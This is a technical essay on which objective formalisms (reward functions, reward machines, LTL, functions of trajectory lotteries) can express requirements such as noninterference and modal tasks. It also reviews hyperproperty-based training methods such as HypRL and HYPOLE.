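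Discounting causes a different failure. Suppose a server has received a request and responds at each step with probability α. If α is 0.0001, the average wait is 10,000 steps, but a response comes eventually with probability 1. If α is 0, it never comes. The requirement "a response comes eventually, at any delay" therefore ranks all positive values of α equally and 0 below them. With a reward of 1 for the response and a discount factor of 0.99, the expected return is α / (1 − 0.99(1 − α)), which is 1 for α = 1, about 0.01 for α = 0.0001 and 0 for α = 0. Subramani and colleagues prove, for an agent that can either stay in a state or leave it forever, that the return under an ordinary reward function or a reward machine cannot make the jump needed to express such a requirement. A score for the whole run can express it by giving 1 to every run with a response and 0 to every other run.

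| Requirement | Ordinary reward function | Reward machine | Any score for a whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose different actions in two states that every run visits | No | Yes | Yes |
| A response comes eventually, at any delay | No | No | Yes |
| Noninterference, when each run has one secret | No | No | No |

A better score for single runs could express the first two requirements but not noninterference, because whether a run is acceptable under noninterference depends on other runs of the same service.

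### Requirements on what must remain possible

Some instructions concern what an agent could do, whether or not it does it. Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks. Their main example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". The agent need not return, but it must never enter a state from which returning is impossible.

A modal reward function R◇(s, a, τ) depends on the current state s, the action a, and the environment's rule τ for the next state, so the reward can reflect where the agent could go from its current state. For instance, it might be 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering a state with no way back. A modal reward is vacuous if some ordinary reward function ranks the policies the same way under every τ.

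They prove that for any modal reward and any particular τ, some ordinary reward function ranks the policies in the same way. This is easy to prove, because once τ is fixed, R◇(s, a, τ) depends only on s and a. They also prove that unless the modal reward is vacuous, no single ordinary reward function gives the same ranking as the modal reward for every τ.

An example shows why the second part holds. Suppose a robot can enter room B or room C and stay there. In one building, the door of room B locks behind it, and in another, the door of room C does. The instruction favours room C in the first building and room B in the second. But each policy produces the same trajectory in both buildings, so an ordinary reward function ranks the two policies the same way in both and must be wrong in one of them.

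This matters less if the designer knows the environment completely, because they can then list the states with no way back and penalise them. Skalse and Abate argue that doing so is laborious and goes against the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let agents learn in environments that nobody has fully described. They also give a practical reason for wanting modal tasks. A simulator may underestimate risk, so an agent trained in one may be safer if it avoids both dangerous states and states from which it could quickly reach them.

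They sketch, but did not implement, a learning method in which the agent also learns to estimate how well it could perform a second task, such as returning to the start. The reward for its main task depends on that estimate.

Modal tasks and noninterference both depend on runs that may never happen. For a modal task, the environment alone determines which of these runs are possible, so a complete map of the environment is enough to write an ordinary reward function. Noninterference, however, depends on what the policy itself would do with another secret. The owner of the bit service knows the environment completely, including the probability of each secret, and still cannot write a reward function that ranks the safe services above the leaky ones.

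## What Subramani and colleagues proved about stating objectives

No reward function can rank the two safe versions of the bit service above the two leaky ones, so an owner who wants noninterference has to state the objective another way. Subramani and colleagues compared seventeen ways of stating an objective, which they call objective-specification formalisms. Developers already use some of them, while others are mathematical ideals that nobody knows how to optimise in general.

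### When one formalism can express another

An objective expresses a ranking of policies. The ranking may contain ties, but it must compare every pair of policies, and if π₁ is at least as good as π₂ and π₂ is at least as good as π₃, then π₁ must be at least as good as π₃. Environments have finitely many states and actions. Policies are stationary, meaning that the agent's action probabilities depend only on the current state.

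Formalism X can express formalism Y if X can produce every ranking that Y can, in every such environment:

Ord_X(E) ⊇ Ord_Y(E) for every environment E,

where Ord_X(E) is the set of rankings that X can produce in E. To prove that X cannot express Y, it is enough to find one environment and one ranking.

Subramani and colleagues chose rankings because they knew of no more detailed way to compare formalisms. An owner who only wants to divide policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, as Abel and colleagues did, can do so by adding a cutoff to a ranking.

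### Steps, trajectories, lotteries and policies

The formalisms differ mainly in whether the owner assigns a value to a single step, a whole trajectory, a trajectory lottery or the policy itself. A trajectory lottery is the probability distribution over trajectories that a policy produces in an environment.

A related object is the occupancy measure, which records how much a policy uses each transition from a state s through an action a to a state s′:

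m_π(s, a, s′) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a, sₜ₊₁ = s′).

The discount factor γ makes later visits count for less. If an agent repeats one transition forever and γ is 0.9, the entry for that transition is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. In the bit service, y is chosen at the first step, so discounting does not affect it. If h is 1 in a quarter of all runs, "copy" has the entry 3/4 for answering 0 to the secret 0, 1/4 for answering 1 to the secret 1, and 0 for the other two combinations. The expected return under a reward function R is the sum of R(s, a, s′) · m_π(s, a, s′) over all transitions.

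| What the owner values | Formalism | What determines a policy's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Markov rewards (ordinary reward functions) | Expected discounted sum of rewards |
| Steps | Limit average rewards | Long-run average reward per step |
| Steps | Reward machines | Expected discounted sum, where rewards can depend on a finite memory of the run |
| Steps | Regularised reinforcement learning | Expected discounted sum, plus a term at each step that depends on the policy's action probabilities there |
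| Trajectories | LTL | Probability that a trajectory satisfies a formula |
| Trajectories | Inner nonlinear Markov rewards | Expected value of f(return) |
| Trajectories | Inner multi-objective | Expected value of f(return 1, …, return k) |
| Trajectories | Functions of trajectories | Expected value of any score for a whole trajectory |
| Lotteries | Outer nonlinear Markov rewards | f(expected return) |
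| Lotteries | Outer multi-objective | f(expected return 1, …, expected return k) |
| Lotteries | Functions of occupancy measures | Any number computed from the occupancy measure |
| Lotteries | Functions of trajectory lotteries | Any number computed from the lottery |
| Lotteries | Generalised outer multi-objective | A direct ranking of lists of expected returns |
| Lotteries | Occupancy measure orderings | A direct ranking of occupancy measures |
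| Lotteries | Trajectory lottery orderings | A direct ranking of lotteries |
| Policies | Functions of policies | Any number assigned to the policy |
| Policies | Policy orderings | A direct ranking of policies |

"Inner" formalisms apply f to each run's return before averaging, and "outer" ones apply it to the average return. Suppose half of a policy's runs have return 0 and half have return 1, and f(x) is 1 if x is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The inner value is 0.5 because half of the runs reach the threshold, while the outer value is 1 because the average return, 0.5, reaches it. The two response-time contracts differed in the same way, since one limited the mean within each run and the other limited the mean over all runs.

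### The diagram

Subramani and colleagues summarise the results in a diagram that places more expressive formalisms above less expressive ones. Some are equally expressive, so the seventeen formalisms occupy only eleven positions.

Markov rewards, limit average rewards and LTL are at the bottom of the expressiveness ordering, and none of them can express everything that either of the others can. Reward machines, regularised reinforcement learning and outer nonlinear Markov rewards can each express everything Markov rewards can, and each adds different objectives. A function of trajectories can express whatever LTL, limit average rewards and reward machines can, but not some rankings that regularised reinforcement learning and outer nonlinear Markov rewards can produce. A function of trajectory lotteries can express everything that all of these can.

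Above that point the diagram splits, because functions of policies and direct rankings of lotteries can each produce rankings that the other cannot. Policy orderings are at the top by definition, since the owner writes down the whole ranking.

### Why the practical formalisms are not interchangeable

Five of the more practical formalisms are reward machines, LTL, limit average rewards, regularised reinforcement learning and outer nonlinear Markov rewards. For any two of them, each can produce a ranking that the other cannot. The proofs use very small environments:

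| Ranking | Can express it | Cannot express it |
|---|---|---|
| Always taking action a is better than always taking b, which is better than always taking c | Markov rewards, limit average rewards | LTL |
| Of two routes to the same final state, one is better | Markov rewards, LTL | Limit average rewards |
| Never leaving a state is better than leaving it with any positive probability, however small | LTL, limit average rewards | Markov rewards, reward machines |
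| Policies that sometimes take each of three actions are better than policies that never take one of them | LTL, reward machines | Outer nonlinear Markov rewards |
| Two deterministic choices tie, and both are better than a random choice between them | Regularised reinforcement learning | Any function of trajectories |

LTL cannot express the ranking of a, b and c because a policy that always takes one action produces a single trajectory, which either satisfies a formula or does not. A formula can therefore sort the three policies into at most two levels. Limit average rewards are unaffected by anything that happens only finitely often. A single reward of 1,000 adds 0.001 to the average over a million steps, and nothing in the limit. Limit average rewards would rank all four versions of the bit service equally, because every run soon reaches the same end state.

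Outer nonlinear Markov rewards fail on the three actions because different mixtures of actions can have the same average reward. If a, b and c give rewards of 0, 1 and 2, a policy that always takes b averages 1 per step, and so does a policy that takes each action a third of the time. Any function f applied to that average gives both policies the same value. Other choices of rewards lead to a similar tie.

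Regularised reinforcement learning can reward or penalise randomness, which no function of trajectories can do here. But it still cannot express noninterference for the bit service. Its extra term depends on the action probabilities in one state at a time, so the two safe services have the same total score as the two leaky ones.

LTL is also concise and intuitive to people, which the diagram does not show. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) recommends logics for stating objectives for these reasons. These advantages do not extend to requirements that compare runs, because LTL cannot express them.

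### "At least half the time"

One proof applies directly to requirements about all runs together. Suppose an agent chooses once between A and B, and each choice leads to its own end state. The owner wants the agent to choose A with probability at least 0.5 and does not care how far above 0.5 it is. Policies that choose A with probability 0.6 and 0.9 should therefore tie, and both should rank above one that chooses A with probability 0.4.

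Let f(A) and f(B) be any scores for the two possible trajectories. A policy that chooses A with probability p has the expected score

J(p) = p f(A) + (1 − p) f(B) = f(B) + p (f(A) − f(B)).

The difference between J(0.9) and J(0.6) is 0.3 (f(A) − f(B)). If the two policies tie, then f(A) = f(B), so J(p) is the same for every p and the policy with probability 0.4 ties with them too. Therefore, no expected score can produce the owner's ranking. Subramani and colleagues give this argument with the probabilities 1, 0.5 and 0.

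Outer nonlinear Markov rewards can express the ranking. The owner gives a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B, so the expected return is p. The owner then chooses an f that maps every p of at least 0.5 to 1 and every smaller p to 0.

The limit applies no matter how complex a trajectory's score is. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) trains agents on scores from formal specifications of whole trajectories, including patterns that require counting, such as n steps of one kind followed by n of another. These scores need not break down into rewards for single steps. But the agent still maximises the expected score, so this method cannot express "A at least half the time" either.

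### Noninterference from one reward, or from many

A function applied after averaging is enough to express noninterference for the bit service. As before, q is the probability that the secret is 1, and p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of outputting 1 when h is 0 and when h is 1. The owner gives a reward of 1/(1 − q) for answering 1 to the secret 0, a reward of −1/q for answering 1 to the secret 1, and 0 otherwise. The expected return is then p₀ − p₁. With f(x) = −|x|, the value of a policy is

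−|p₀ − p₁|.

Every safe policy gets 0, including randomized ones, while "copy" and "negation" both get −1. A policy with p₀ = 0 and p₁ = 0.2 leaks a little and gets −0.2. Subramani and colleagues use the same method with f(x) = |x| to express the opposite XOR task in an environment that alternates between two states.

One reward function is no longer enough if the service has three possible outputs. Describing a policy then takes four numbers, two for each secret. Describing a safe policy takes only two, because its output probabilities are the same for both secrets. Fixing the expected return removes only one of the four degrees of freedom, so some leaky policies have the same expected return as the safe policy that gives each output with probability 1/3, and no f can separate them. Two reward functions are enough if one measures the difference between the two secrets in the probability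 of output 1 and the other measures the difference for output 2.

How many reward functions might an owner need in general? Subramani and colleagues prove that functions of trajectory lotteries, functions of occupancy measures and functions of many expected returns are equally expressive. The proof has two parts:

- Two stationary policies have the same occupancy measure exactly when they produce the same lottery. The share of a state's total occupancy that goes to each action is the policy's probability of taking that action there. The occupancy measure therefore determines how the policy behaves in every state it visits, and so determines the lottery.
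- For each transition, the owner can define a reward function that gives 1 for that transition and 0 for every other. Its expected return is the transition's entry in the occupancy measure, so all these returns together reproduce the whole measure.

This construction uses |S||A||S| reward functions, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The bit service has three states (two secrets and an end state) and two actions, so the construction uses 18 reward functions, although one was enough. For an environment with 1,000 states and 10 actions, it would use 10 million.

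Another equivalence depends on unlimited precision. Inner nonlinear Markov rewards are as expressive as functions of trajectories because the return can encode an entire trajectory. Suppose an environment has nine transitions, numbered 0 to 8, the reward for each transition is its number, and γ is 1/10. A trajectory that begins with transitions 3, 0 and 7 then has a return of 3.07…, and the remaining digits list its remaining transitions. The function f can decode the return and assign the trajectory any score. A computer that stores about 16 digits would lose every transition after about the 16th.

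### The probabilistic counterpart of a hyperproperty

The definitions that Subramani and colleagues use suggest a connection with hyperproperties, though they do not mention one. A hyperproperty allows or forbids a system's whole set of traces. A trajectory lottery contains the same kind of set, with probabilities attached. A function that gives 1 to some lotteries and 0 to others is therefore the probabilistic counterpart of a hyperproperty. The functions of trajectories lower in the diagram correspond to trace properties, since they evaluate each run separately.

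A function of lotteries can take probabilities into account, so it can reject the service that outputs h in 99 runs out of 100, even though a possibilistic requirement accepts that service.

A yes-or-no requirement also has to be turned into a ranking of policies. The simplest ranking has two levels, with all allowed policies tied above all forbidden ones. Ranking policies by −|p₀ − p₁| is finer, since it puts smaller leaks above larger ones. A function of lotteries can express either ranking.

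A function that gives each policy a single score cannot always rank policies by secrecy first and by usefulness only to break ties. It fails if leakage can take any value from 0 to 1 and policies with equal leakage can differ in usefulness. Each level of leakage would then need its own interval of scores, with no overlap between intervals. Every interval contains a fraction, so each level would have a fraction of its own. But there are more levels than fractions, because fractions can be put in a numbered list and the numbers from 0 to 1 cannot. Subramani and colleagues use this argument to show that a direct ranking of lotteries can express some objectives that no function of policies can. An owner who only distinguishes safe policies from leaky ones avoids the problem. If usefulness runs from 0 to 1, adding 2 points to the score of every safe policy puts secrecy first.

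Lotteries also leave out what a policy would do in situations that never arise. If the secret is always 0, "copy" and "always 0" produce the same lottery, so no function of lotteries can rank one above the other, though a function of policies can. Hyperproperties have the same limitation, because a system's traces include only runs that can happen. An owner who expects the secret to be 1 someday should include that possibility in the environment.

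### The claim in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes to build guarantees from three components. A world model predicts the effects of an AI system's outputs, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. "Safety" here covers the most important requirements on correct behaviour, not only the trace properties known as safety properties.

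The formal definition makes the policy an input to the safety specification, which allows specifications high in the diagram. One suggested form is a set of linear inequalities on the probabilities of reaching certain states, such as "reach the goal with probability at least 0.9 and the hazard with probability at most 0.001". Specifications may include bounded reward functions but not unbounded ones, because it should be possible to satisfy a specification completely and so "relieve optimisation pressure". The requirement to choose A at least half the time relieves this pressure because an agent that meets it gains nothing by choosing A more often, whereas under an expected score that favours A, the agent keeps gaining until it always chooses A.

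The paper cites three works for its claim that reward functions "cannot typically express" hyperproperties. The same claim covers probabilistic temporal logics and causal counterfactual queries. None of the three works states the result for hyperproperties:

| Cited work | What it contributes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Seshia and colleagues | Examples of hyperproperties among the standard requirements on neural networks | Any result about what reward functions can express |
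| Skalse and Abate | Proofs that ordinary reward functions cannot express certain multi-objective, risk-sensitive and modal tasks | A general result about hyperproperties |
| Subramani and colleagues | Proofs about which rankings of policies each formalism can express | The word "hyperproperty", which appears in neither the main text nor the appendices |

The citations fit the other two kinds of requirement better than they fit hyperproperties. Subramani and colleagues prove that LTL can express rankings that reward functions cannot, and modal tasks, like counterfactual queries, concern what could have happened. For hyperproperties, the reader has to work out how to turn a set of allowed systems into a ranking of policies. Once that is done, the proof about the four services shows that the claim holds for noninterference, and the proof about choosing A at least half the time shows that it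 holds for some probability thresholds.

In one of the paper's examples, an AI system allocates a data centre's computers among several customers, and the world model includes isolation between them. If the allocation for one customer depends on how much computing another is using, the first customer may learn something about the second. The owner would then need to add noninterference to the specification, and a reward for efficient allocation would not provide it.

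### The objection from rational choice

Richard Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), which treats reward functions as one possible notation for goals, also reports a limit on what Markov rewards can express.

A defender of the hypothesis can answer that the rankings it does not cover are unreasonable. Subramani and colleagues set out this objection in an appendix, using the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of independence and continuity. Continuity means, roughly, that no lottery is infinitely better or worse than another. If owners ought to respect both axioms, there may be little to gain from objectives more expressive than functions of trajectories. Noninterference violates independence, as we saw in the example of mixing safe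 and leaky services.

Subramani and colleagues leave the question open. The objection seems fairly strong against thresholds. An owner who wants A at least half the time prefers a certainty of A to a certainty of B, but ranks a 40% chance of A no higher than no chance. Someone who cared about getting A would probably prefer the 40% chance. Such a threshold makes more sense as a rule that is easy to enforce than as a full account of what the owner wants.

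The objection is weaker against secrecy. A common argument for independence is that a mixture becomes one of its components once the coin is tossed, so it cannot be better than all of them. But when a hidden coin toss determines whether "copy" or "negation" is used, the observer never learns the result. The owner values the observer's ignorance, which depends on the mixture as a whole. If the observer does learn the result, the output reveals the secret and the argument is sound again. An owner who relies on such a mixture must therefore protect the result of the toss as carefully as the secret.

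A defender of the reward hypothesis could also count the trace (0, 0) from a leaky service and the same trace from a safe service as different outcomes. The ranking then no longer violates independence, and an expected score can represent it. But the score now depends on the policy as well as the trajectory, so nobody can compute it from the record of a run. Distinguishing outcomes this way would let an expected score represent almost any ranking of policies, so the reward hypothesis would rule out little.

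Subramani and colleagues cite three defences of rewards, including *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, that add further axioms and derive single-step rewards from them. All three let the discount factor vary between transitions, whereas the comparison of the seventeen formalisms keeps it constant.

### Policies with memory

The restriction to stationary policies matters for secrets. Suppose a service receives a secret bit h and then outputs two bits. A safe service tosses a fair coin for each output bit. A leaky service tosses a fair coin for the first bit, then repeats that bit if h is 0 and outputs the opposite if h is 1. An observer can always learn h from the leaky service by comparing the two output bits.

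At each step, both services output 0 and 1 equally often for either secret, so they have the same occupancy measure. Every ordinary reward function therefore gives them the same expected return, and no list of such functions, however long, can distinguish them. Their trajectory lotteries differ because the leaky service never outputs two equal bits when h is 1. The example does not contradict the equivalence theorem, because the leaky service is not stationary: its second output depends on its first.

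Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that the equivalence fails for policies with memory. Reward machines, which are near the bottom of their diagram, can then express some rankings that occupancy measures cannot. All the proofs that one formalism cannot express another still hold, because adding policies to a ranking does not make it easier to express. Several of the positive results remain open for policies with memory. The case of policies with memory matters for *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose definition of a policy allows actions to depend on all past observations and actions.

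One remedy is to store the history in the state. If the state in the example included the first bit, the many-rewards construction would work again. But a service that outputs 100 bits has 2¹⁰⁰ possible output histories, and the number of reward functions grows with the square of the number of states.

### Expressive power and training

The diagram does not show which objectives an agent can learn. Subramani and colleagues ran no experiments, but they suspect that none of the formalisms at the top is tractable to optimise in general. They suggest repeating the comparison under more realistic conditions, such as limited numerical precision, a maximum number of reward functions or a requirement that f be continuous. Requiring continuity would exclude the sharp threshold at 0.5 but not −|p₀ − p₁|, which changes gradually as a policy leaks less.

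They also point out a problem for reward learning, in which a developer trains a model to predict people's judgements and uses its output as the reward. Many such models assign a number to each transition, which works only if an ordinary reward function can express what people want. If it can't, more data will not fix the problem. For noninterference, even a model that perfectly predicts people's judgements of single runs cannot rank the safe services above the leaky ones.

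## Training a policy to meet a hyperproperty

No reward for single runs can express noninterference, so training for it requires another method. A trainer can score two runs together, or recompute the reward each time the policy changes. HypRL learns from a HyperLTL formula and trains one policy for each run variable in the formula. With a complete model of the environment, an algorithm can sometimes compute a policy directly.

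### Scoring pairs of runs

Suppose the secret bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The trainer runs the service twice, with independent secrets, and deducts one point if the outputs differ. "Always 0" never loses a point. "Copy" loses one whenever the secrets differ, which is half the time, so it averages −0.5. A service that ignores the secret and outputs the result of a fair coin toss also averages −0.5, even though it leaks nothing.

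This score depends only on how often the service outputs 1. If it outputs 1 in a fraction m of runs, two outputs differ with probability 2m(1 − m), which is 0 only when m is 0 or 1. The best-scoring services are therefore "always 0" and "always 1", which are also the only ones that meet observational determinism. Probabilistic noninterference also allows the coin toss, so it needs a different score.

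Pairs of runs with the same secret show how much the output varies for reasons other than the secret. The trainer can therefore deduct a point when both the secrets and the outputs differ, and add a point when the outputs differ but the secrets are the same.

| Service | Deduct for any difference in output | Also add for differences under the same secret |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin | −0.5 | −0.25 + 0.25 = 0 |
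| Copy | −0.5 | −0.5 + 0 = −0.5 |
| Negation | −0.5 | −0.5 + 0 = −0.5 |

In general, the average of the second score is −½(p₀ − p₁)², where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of outputting 1 when the secret is 0 and when it is 1. Every safe service therefore averages 0, and every other service averages less. The impossibility proof does not apply here because it requires the expected score to be linear in the policy's probabilities. Both runs come from the same policy, so the average contains products of those probabilities.

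The outputs in a pair can also be whole sequences. In the leaky service whose first output bit is a coin toss, the second bit repeats or reverses the first, depending on the secret. Two runs with different secrets always produce different output sequences, while two runs with the same secret do so half the time. The service's average score is −0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25, compared with 0 for a service that tosses a fair coin for each bit. With 100 random output bits, however, the sequences in almost every pair differ whether or not the service leaks, so the trainer would have to compare something simpler than the full sequences.

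### A reward that changes with the policy

If the trainer keeps the policy for the second run fixed, the pair score becomes an ordinary reward for the first run. That reward is right only for the current policy, so the trainer must update it as the policy changes. Convex reinforcement learning uses temporary rewards of this kind. It starts from a loss, which measures how far the policy is from what the owner wants, and rewards whatever would reduce the loss fastest.

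Suppose the loss is (p₀ − p₁)² and the current policy has p₀ = 0.2 and p₁ = 0.8. Raising p₀ reduces the loss at a rate of 1.2, and raising p₁ increases it at the same rate. Up to a constant factor, the reward for outputting 1 is therefore +1.2 when the secret is 0 and −1.2 when it is 1. If training changes each probability by a tenth of the corresponding reward, the probabilities become 0.32 and 0.68. The gap shrinks from 0.6 to 0.36, and the rewards become ±0.72. After ten such steps, the gap is below 0.004. The rewards are 0 when the probabilities are equal.

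The steps have to be small because an agent that fully optimised the first reward would always output 1 for the secret 0 and 0 for the secret 1, which is "negation". The updated reward would then turn it into "copy", and the next one would turn it back. Mixing the new policy with the old one can also prevent this switching. Using "negation" in three eighths of runs and the old policy in the rest gives p₀ = p₁ = 0.5, which is safe if the choice of policy stays hidden.

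A loss is convex if mixing two policies never gives a higher loss than the average of their losses. Training by small improvements then cannot get stuck at a policy that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The loss (p₀ − p₁)², used for probabilistic noninterference, is convex. The chance that two outputs differ, used for observational determinism, is not convex, because "always 0" and "always 1" each have a loss of 0 while an equal mixture of them has a loss of 0.5. Convex reinforcement learning therefore suits probabilistic noninterference better than observational determinism.

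The loss can also miss leaks because it is usually a function of the occupancy measure, which is the same for the leaky service with two output bits as for the safe one. To catch such leaks, a trainer can score pairs of whole runs or add the earlier outputs to the state.

Combining the loss with a reward for useful work usually leaves some leakage. Suppose the service earns 1 point whenever y equals h, and the owner deducts λ(p₀ − p₁)². If the secret h is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and λ is at least 1/4, the best policy has a gap p₁ − p₀ of 1/(4λ). The gap is 0.25 for λ = 1 and 0.025 for λ = 10, but it is never 0. An owner who needs a strict limit on the gap has to set that limit first and raise λ until the policy meets it.

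### Learning from a HyperLTL formula

In *HYPRL*, Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2025) turn a HyperLTL formula into a reward. The conversion is automatic in principle, but they wrote the scoring functions for their experiments by hand. Their main example is a wildfire on a 3 × 3 grid whose rows, from bottom to top, are a–c, d–f and g–i. Fires burn at c, f and i, and the victims are at f and g. A firefighter and a medic start at a. The firefighter must reach every fire, and the medic must reach every victim. They must stay less than 3 cells apart, and the medic may not enter a burning cell before the firefighter has been there.

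The formula is ∀π₁. ∃π₂. ψ, where π₁ is the firefighter's run, π₂ is the medic's run and ψ contains all these conditions. For example, the rule about the burning cell f is ¬f_π₂ U f_π₁.

HypRL first removes "there is". The statement "for every number x there is a larger number y" is true because the function y = x + 1 supplies a suitable y for each x. Logicians call this a Skolem function. In the same way, HypRL replaces the medic's run with a function of the firefighter's run:

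there is a function s such that, for every π₁, ψ(π₁, s(π₁)) holds.

Training searches for s as a policy for the medic. The policy can depend on what the firefighter has done so far but, as in the games used for model checking, not on the firefighter's future moves.

Next, HypRL gives the formula a numerical score, where a positive number means that the runs satisfy it:

| Part of the formula | Score |
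|---|---|
| distance < 3 | 3 − distance |
| ¬φ | Minus the score of φ |
| φ ∧ ψ | The lower of the two scores |
| φ ∨ ψ | The higher of the two scores |
| G φ | The lowest score of φ at any step |
| F φ | The highest score of φ at any step |
| φ U ψ | The best result over all steps, where a step's result is the lower of ψ's score there and φ's lowest score before it |

Being in a cell counts as being at a distance of less than 1 from it, so the score for being there is 1 minus the distance. At the start, the farthest fire, i, is four moves away, so the firefighter's task has a score of 1 − 4 = −3. As the firefighter moves through b, c and f to i, the score rises to −2, −1, 0 and finally 1. A reward for extinguished fires alone would give no feedback until the firefighter reached c. But "and" takes the lowest score, so if the medic's score is lower, the firefighter's progress does not change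 the total.

At each training step, each policy chooses an action, and HypRL scores the runs so far and uses the score as the reward. A standard learning algorithm then updates the policies without needing the environment's transition probabilities.

The policies with the best expected score do not always maximise the probability of satisfying the formula, even for the distance rule alone, although Hsu and colleagues state that they do. If the agents are always 2 cells apart, every run scores 1. If they share a cell in half of the runs and are 3 cells apart in the other half, the average score is 1.5, although half of the runs break the rule.

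### What the HypRL experiments found

In the wildfire example, Hsu and colleagues compared HypRL with two hand-made rewards, using the same learning algorithm (PPO) for all three. One reward gave 50 points for a rescued victim and 10 for an extinguished fire, and the other reversed these amounts. Both deducted 100 points when the agents were too far apart or the medic entered a fire.

| Grid | Reward | Steps to extinguish all fires | Steps to rescue all victims |
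|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | HypRL | 18.9 | 143.6 |
| 3 × 3 | Hand-made, more for victims | 33.4 | 787.0 |
| 3 × 3 | Hand-made, more for fires | 77.1 | Over 1,000 |
| 5 × 5 | HypRL | 59.5 | 8,057.5 |
| 5 × 5 | Hand-made, more for victims | 62.7 | Over 10,000 |
| 5 × 5 | Hand-made, more for fires | 31.2 | 7,057.8 |

HypRL was the best of the three on the small grid but far from perfect, since the firefighter can reach all three fires in four moves. On the larger grid, the reward that favoured fires was faster, but it kept the agents no closer together than the other hand-made reward, under which they were 4.2 cells apart on average, compared with 2.1 under HypRL.

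In another test, two agents had to reach their goals on a map without colliding. The comparison included a shield, a separate component that blocks unsafe actions.

| Map | Steps: ordinary reward | Steps: shield | Steps: HypRL | Collisions: ordinary reward | Collisions: shield | Collisions: HypRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 28.0 | 17.4 | 7.6 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Pentagon | 36.5 | 75.2 | 11.9 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.53 |
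| SUNY | 12.0 | 11.5 | 12.5 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| MIT | 41.3 | 33.5 | 23.2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

HypRL's agents were the fastest on three maps, but they still collided on two of them. Given the margins of error, they collided about as often as agents trained with an ordinary reward. The formula forbids collisions in every run, so these policies do not meet it. The shield prevented all collisions, but agents using it took many more steps on some maps.

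HypRL did well on a fairness task in which two agents shared one resource. Each agent could have used it 50 times per episode, and after training each used it about 40 to 45 times. One hand-made reward led to the maximum total use but divided it very unequally, and the other hand-made rewards also did worse than HypRL on total use and equality combined.

### One policy for each run in the formula

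HypRL trains a separate policy for each trace variable, which is right for a firefighter and a medic because they are different agents. But a single joint record of both agents is then enough to check whether they met the conditions, so the requirement is a trace property of the team as a whole. HypRL's reward scores this joint record. HypRL makes complicated scores easier to write, but it does not remove the limit on what scores for single runs can express.

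Noninterference has two trace variables, which stand for runs of the same service. HypRL would train a separate policy for each, and both policies can see the joint state, including both secrets. If both output the first run's secret, their outputs always agree and the score is perfect, even though the first policy copies its own secret to its output every time. A developer could prevent this by using one policy for both runs and letting it see only the run it is acting in, which amounts to scoring pairs of runs.

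The quantifier "there is" causes a similar problem. Suppose the owner requires that for every run there is another with the opposite secret and the same output. "Copy" fails this requirement, but HypRL could pair it with a second policy that repeats the first run's output whatever its own secret is. Whenever the two secrets differ, the second run is a witness that "copy" could never have produced. If the owner deploys only "copy", the system can't produce these witnesses.

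### Agents that cannot see each other

A medic may not be able to see what the firefighter is doing. *HYPOLE* (Rafieioskouei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) extends HypRL to agents that act only on their own observations. The medic's Skolem function still takes the firefighter's run as input, so another network learns to predict that run from the medic's observations. Training can use information about all the agents, but the finished policies do not need it.

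The experiments were mostly battles in the computer game StarCraft II. On one of the hardest maps, six units face 24 weaker ones, and the formula specified that the agents should hold a narrow passage and attack from there. They won up to about 60% of battles, while agents trained by the same learning algorithm on the game's standard reward for damage, kills and victories won less than 5%. Some of this advantage may come from the tactic itself, which the standard reward does not include. Results also depend heavily on what the formula contains. When Rafieioskouei and colleagues removed the part of another formula that encouraged agents to shoot, the win rate fell to almost zero.

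They also compared "for all, there is" with "for all, for all" on an 8 × 8 wildfire grid, where one algorithm learned in about 500,000 steps with the first version and 800,000 with the second. But the first version is a weaker requirement. In a small example, the firefighter and the medic each have two possible runs, and they must stay close until the firefighter reaches cell i. One of the four combinations breaks this rule, so "for all, for all" holds with probability 0.75. "For all, there is" holds with probability 1, because one of the medic's runs works with both of the firefighter's. If the medic takes the other run, though, the two can still end up too far apart.

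### Planning one run of a known system

Sometimes the owner needs a single plan instead of a policy. *Task and Motion Planning of Dynamic Systems using Hyperproperties* shows how to compute such plans for robots whose movements are deterministic and fully known. In one case, a robot collects packages and takes them to one of three destinations, including a secret one. An observer knows the task and watches the robot's position. Two seconds before the robot reaches the secret destination, its position must match its position at the same moment in another run. That other run must also complete the task but stay out of the secret destination for the next two seconds, so that the observer cannot be sure where the robot is going.

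This formula has only "there is" quantifiers, so the planner can look for both runs in a single optimisation problem. The opposite requirement, that a helpful drone be able to predict the robot's destination, has the form "there is, for all". For this form, the planner proposes a run and then searches for another that would mislead the drone. If it finds one, it adds that run to a list that the next proposal must account for. If there are infinitely many possible control inputs, the search may need a limit on the number of rounds.

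In the first case, secrecy depends on what the observer knows. If the planner always returns the same route for a given destination and the observer has a copy of the planner, the observer can compute the real destination. Noninterference is stricter because it protects the secret even from someone who knows exactly how the system chooses its output.

### Computing a policy from a known model

Even with a complete model of a random environment, no algorithm can find a policy for every probabilistic hyperproperty expressible in a general logic such as HyperPCTL, because model checking for these logics is undecidable on Markov decision processes. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) identifies requirements for which an algorithm can find a policy, often efficiently. These requirements compare the probabilities of reaching certain states, possibly from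 different starting states or under different policies.

Requirements that compare probabilities are easier because, once the policy is fixed, an algorithm can compute each probability separately on the original model. A requirement that two runs always visit a certain state at the same time needs a product of two copies of the model.

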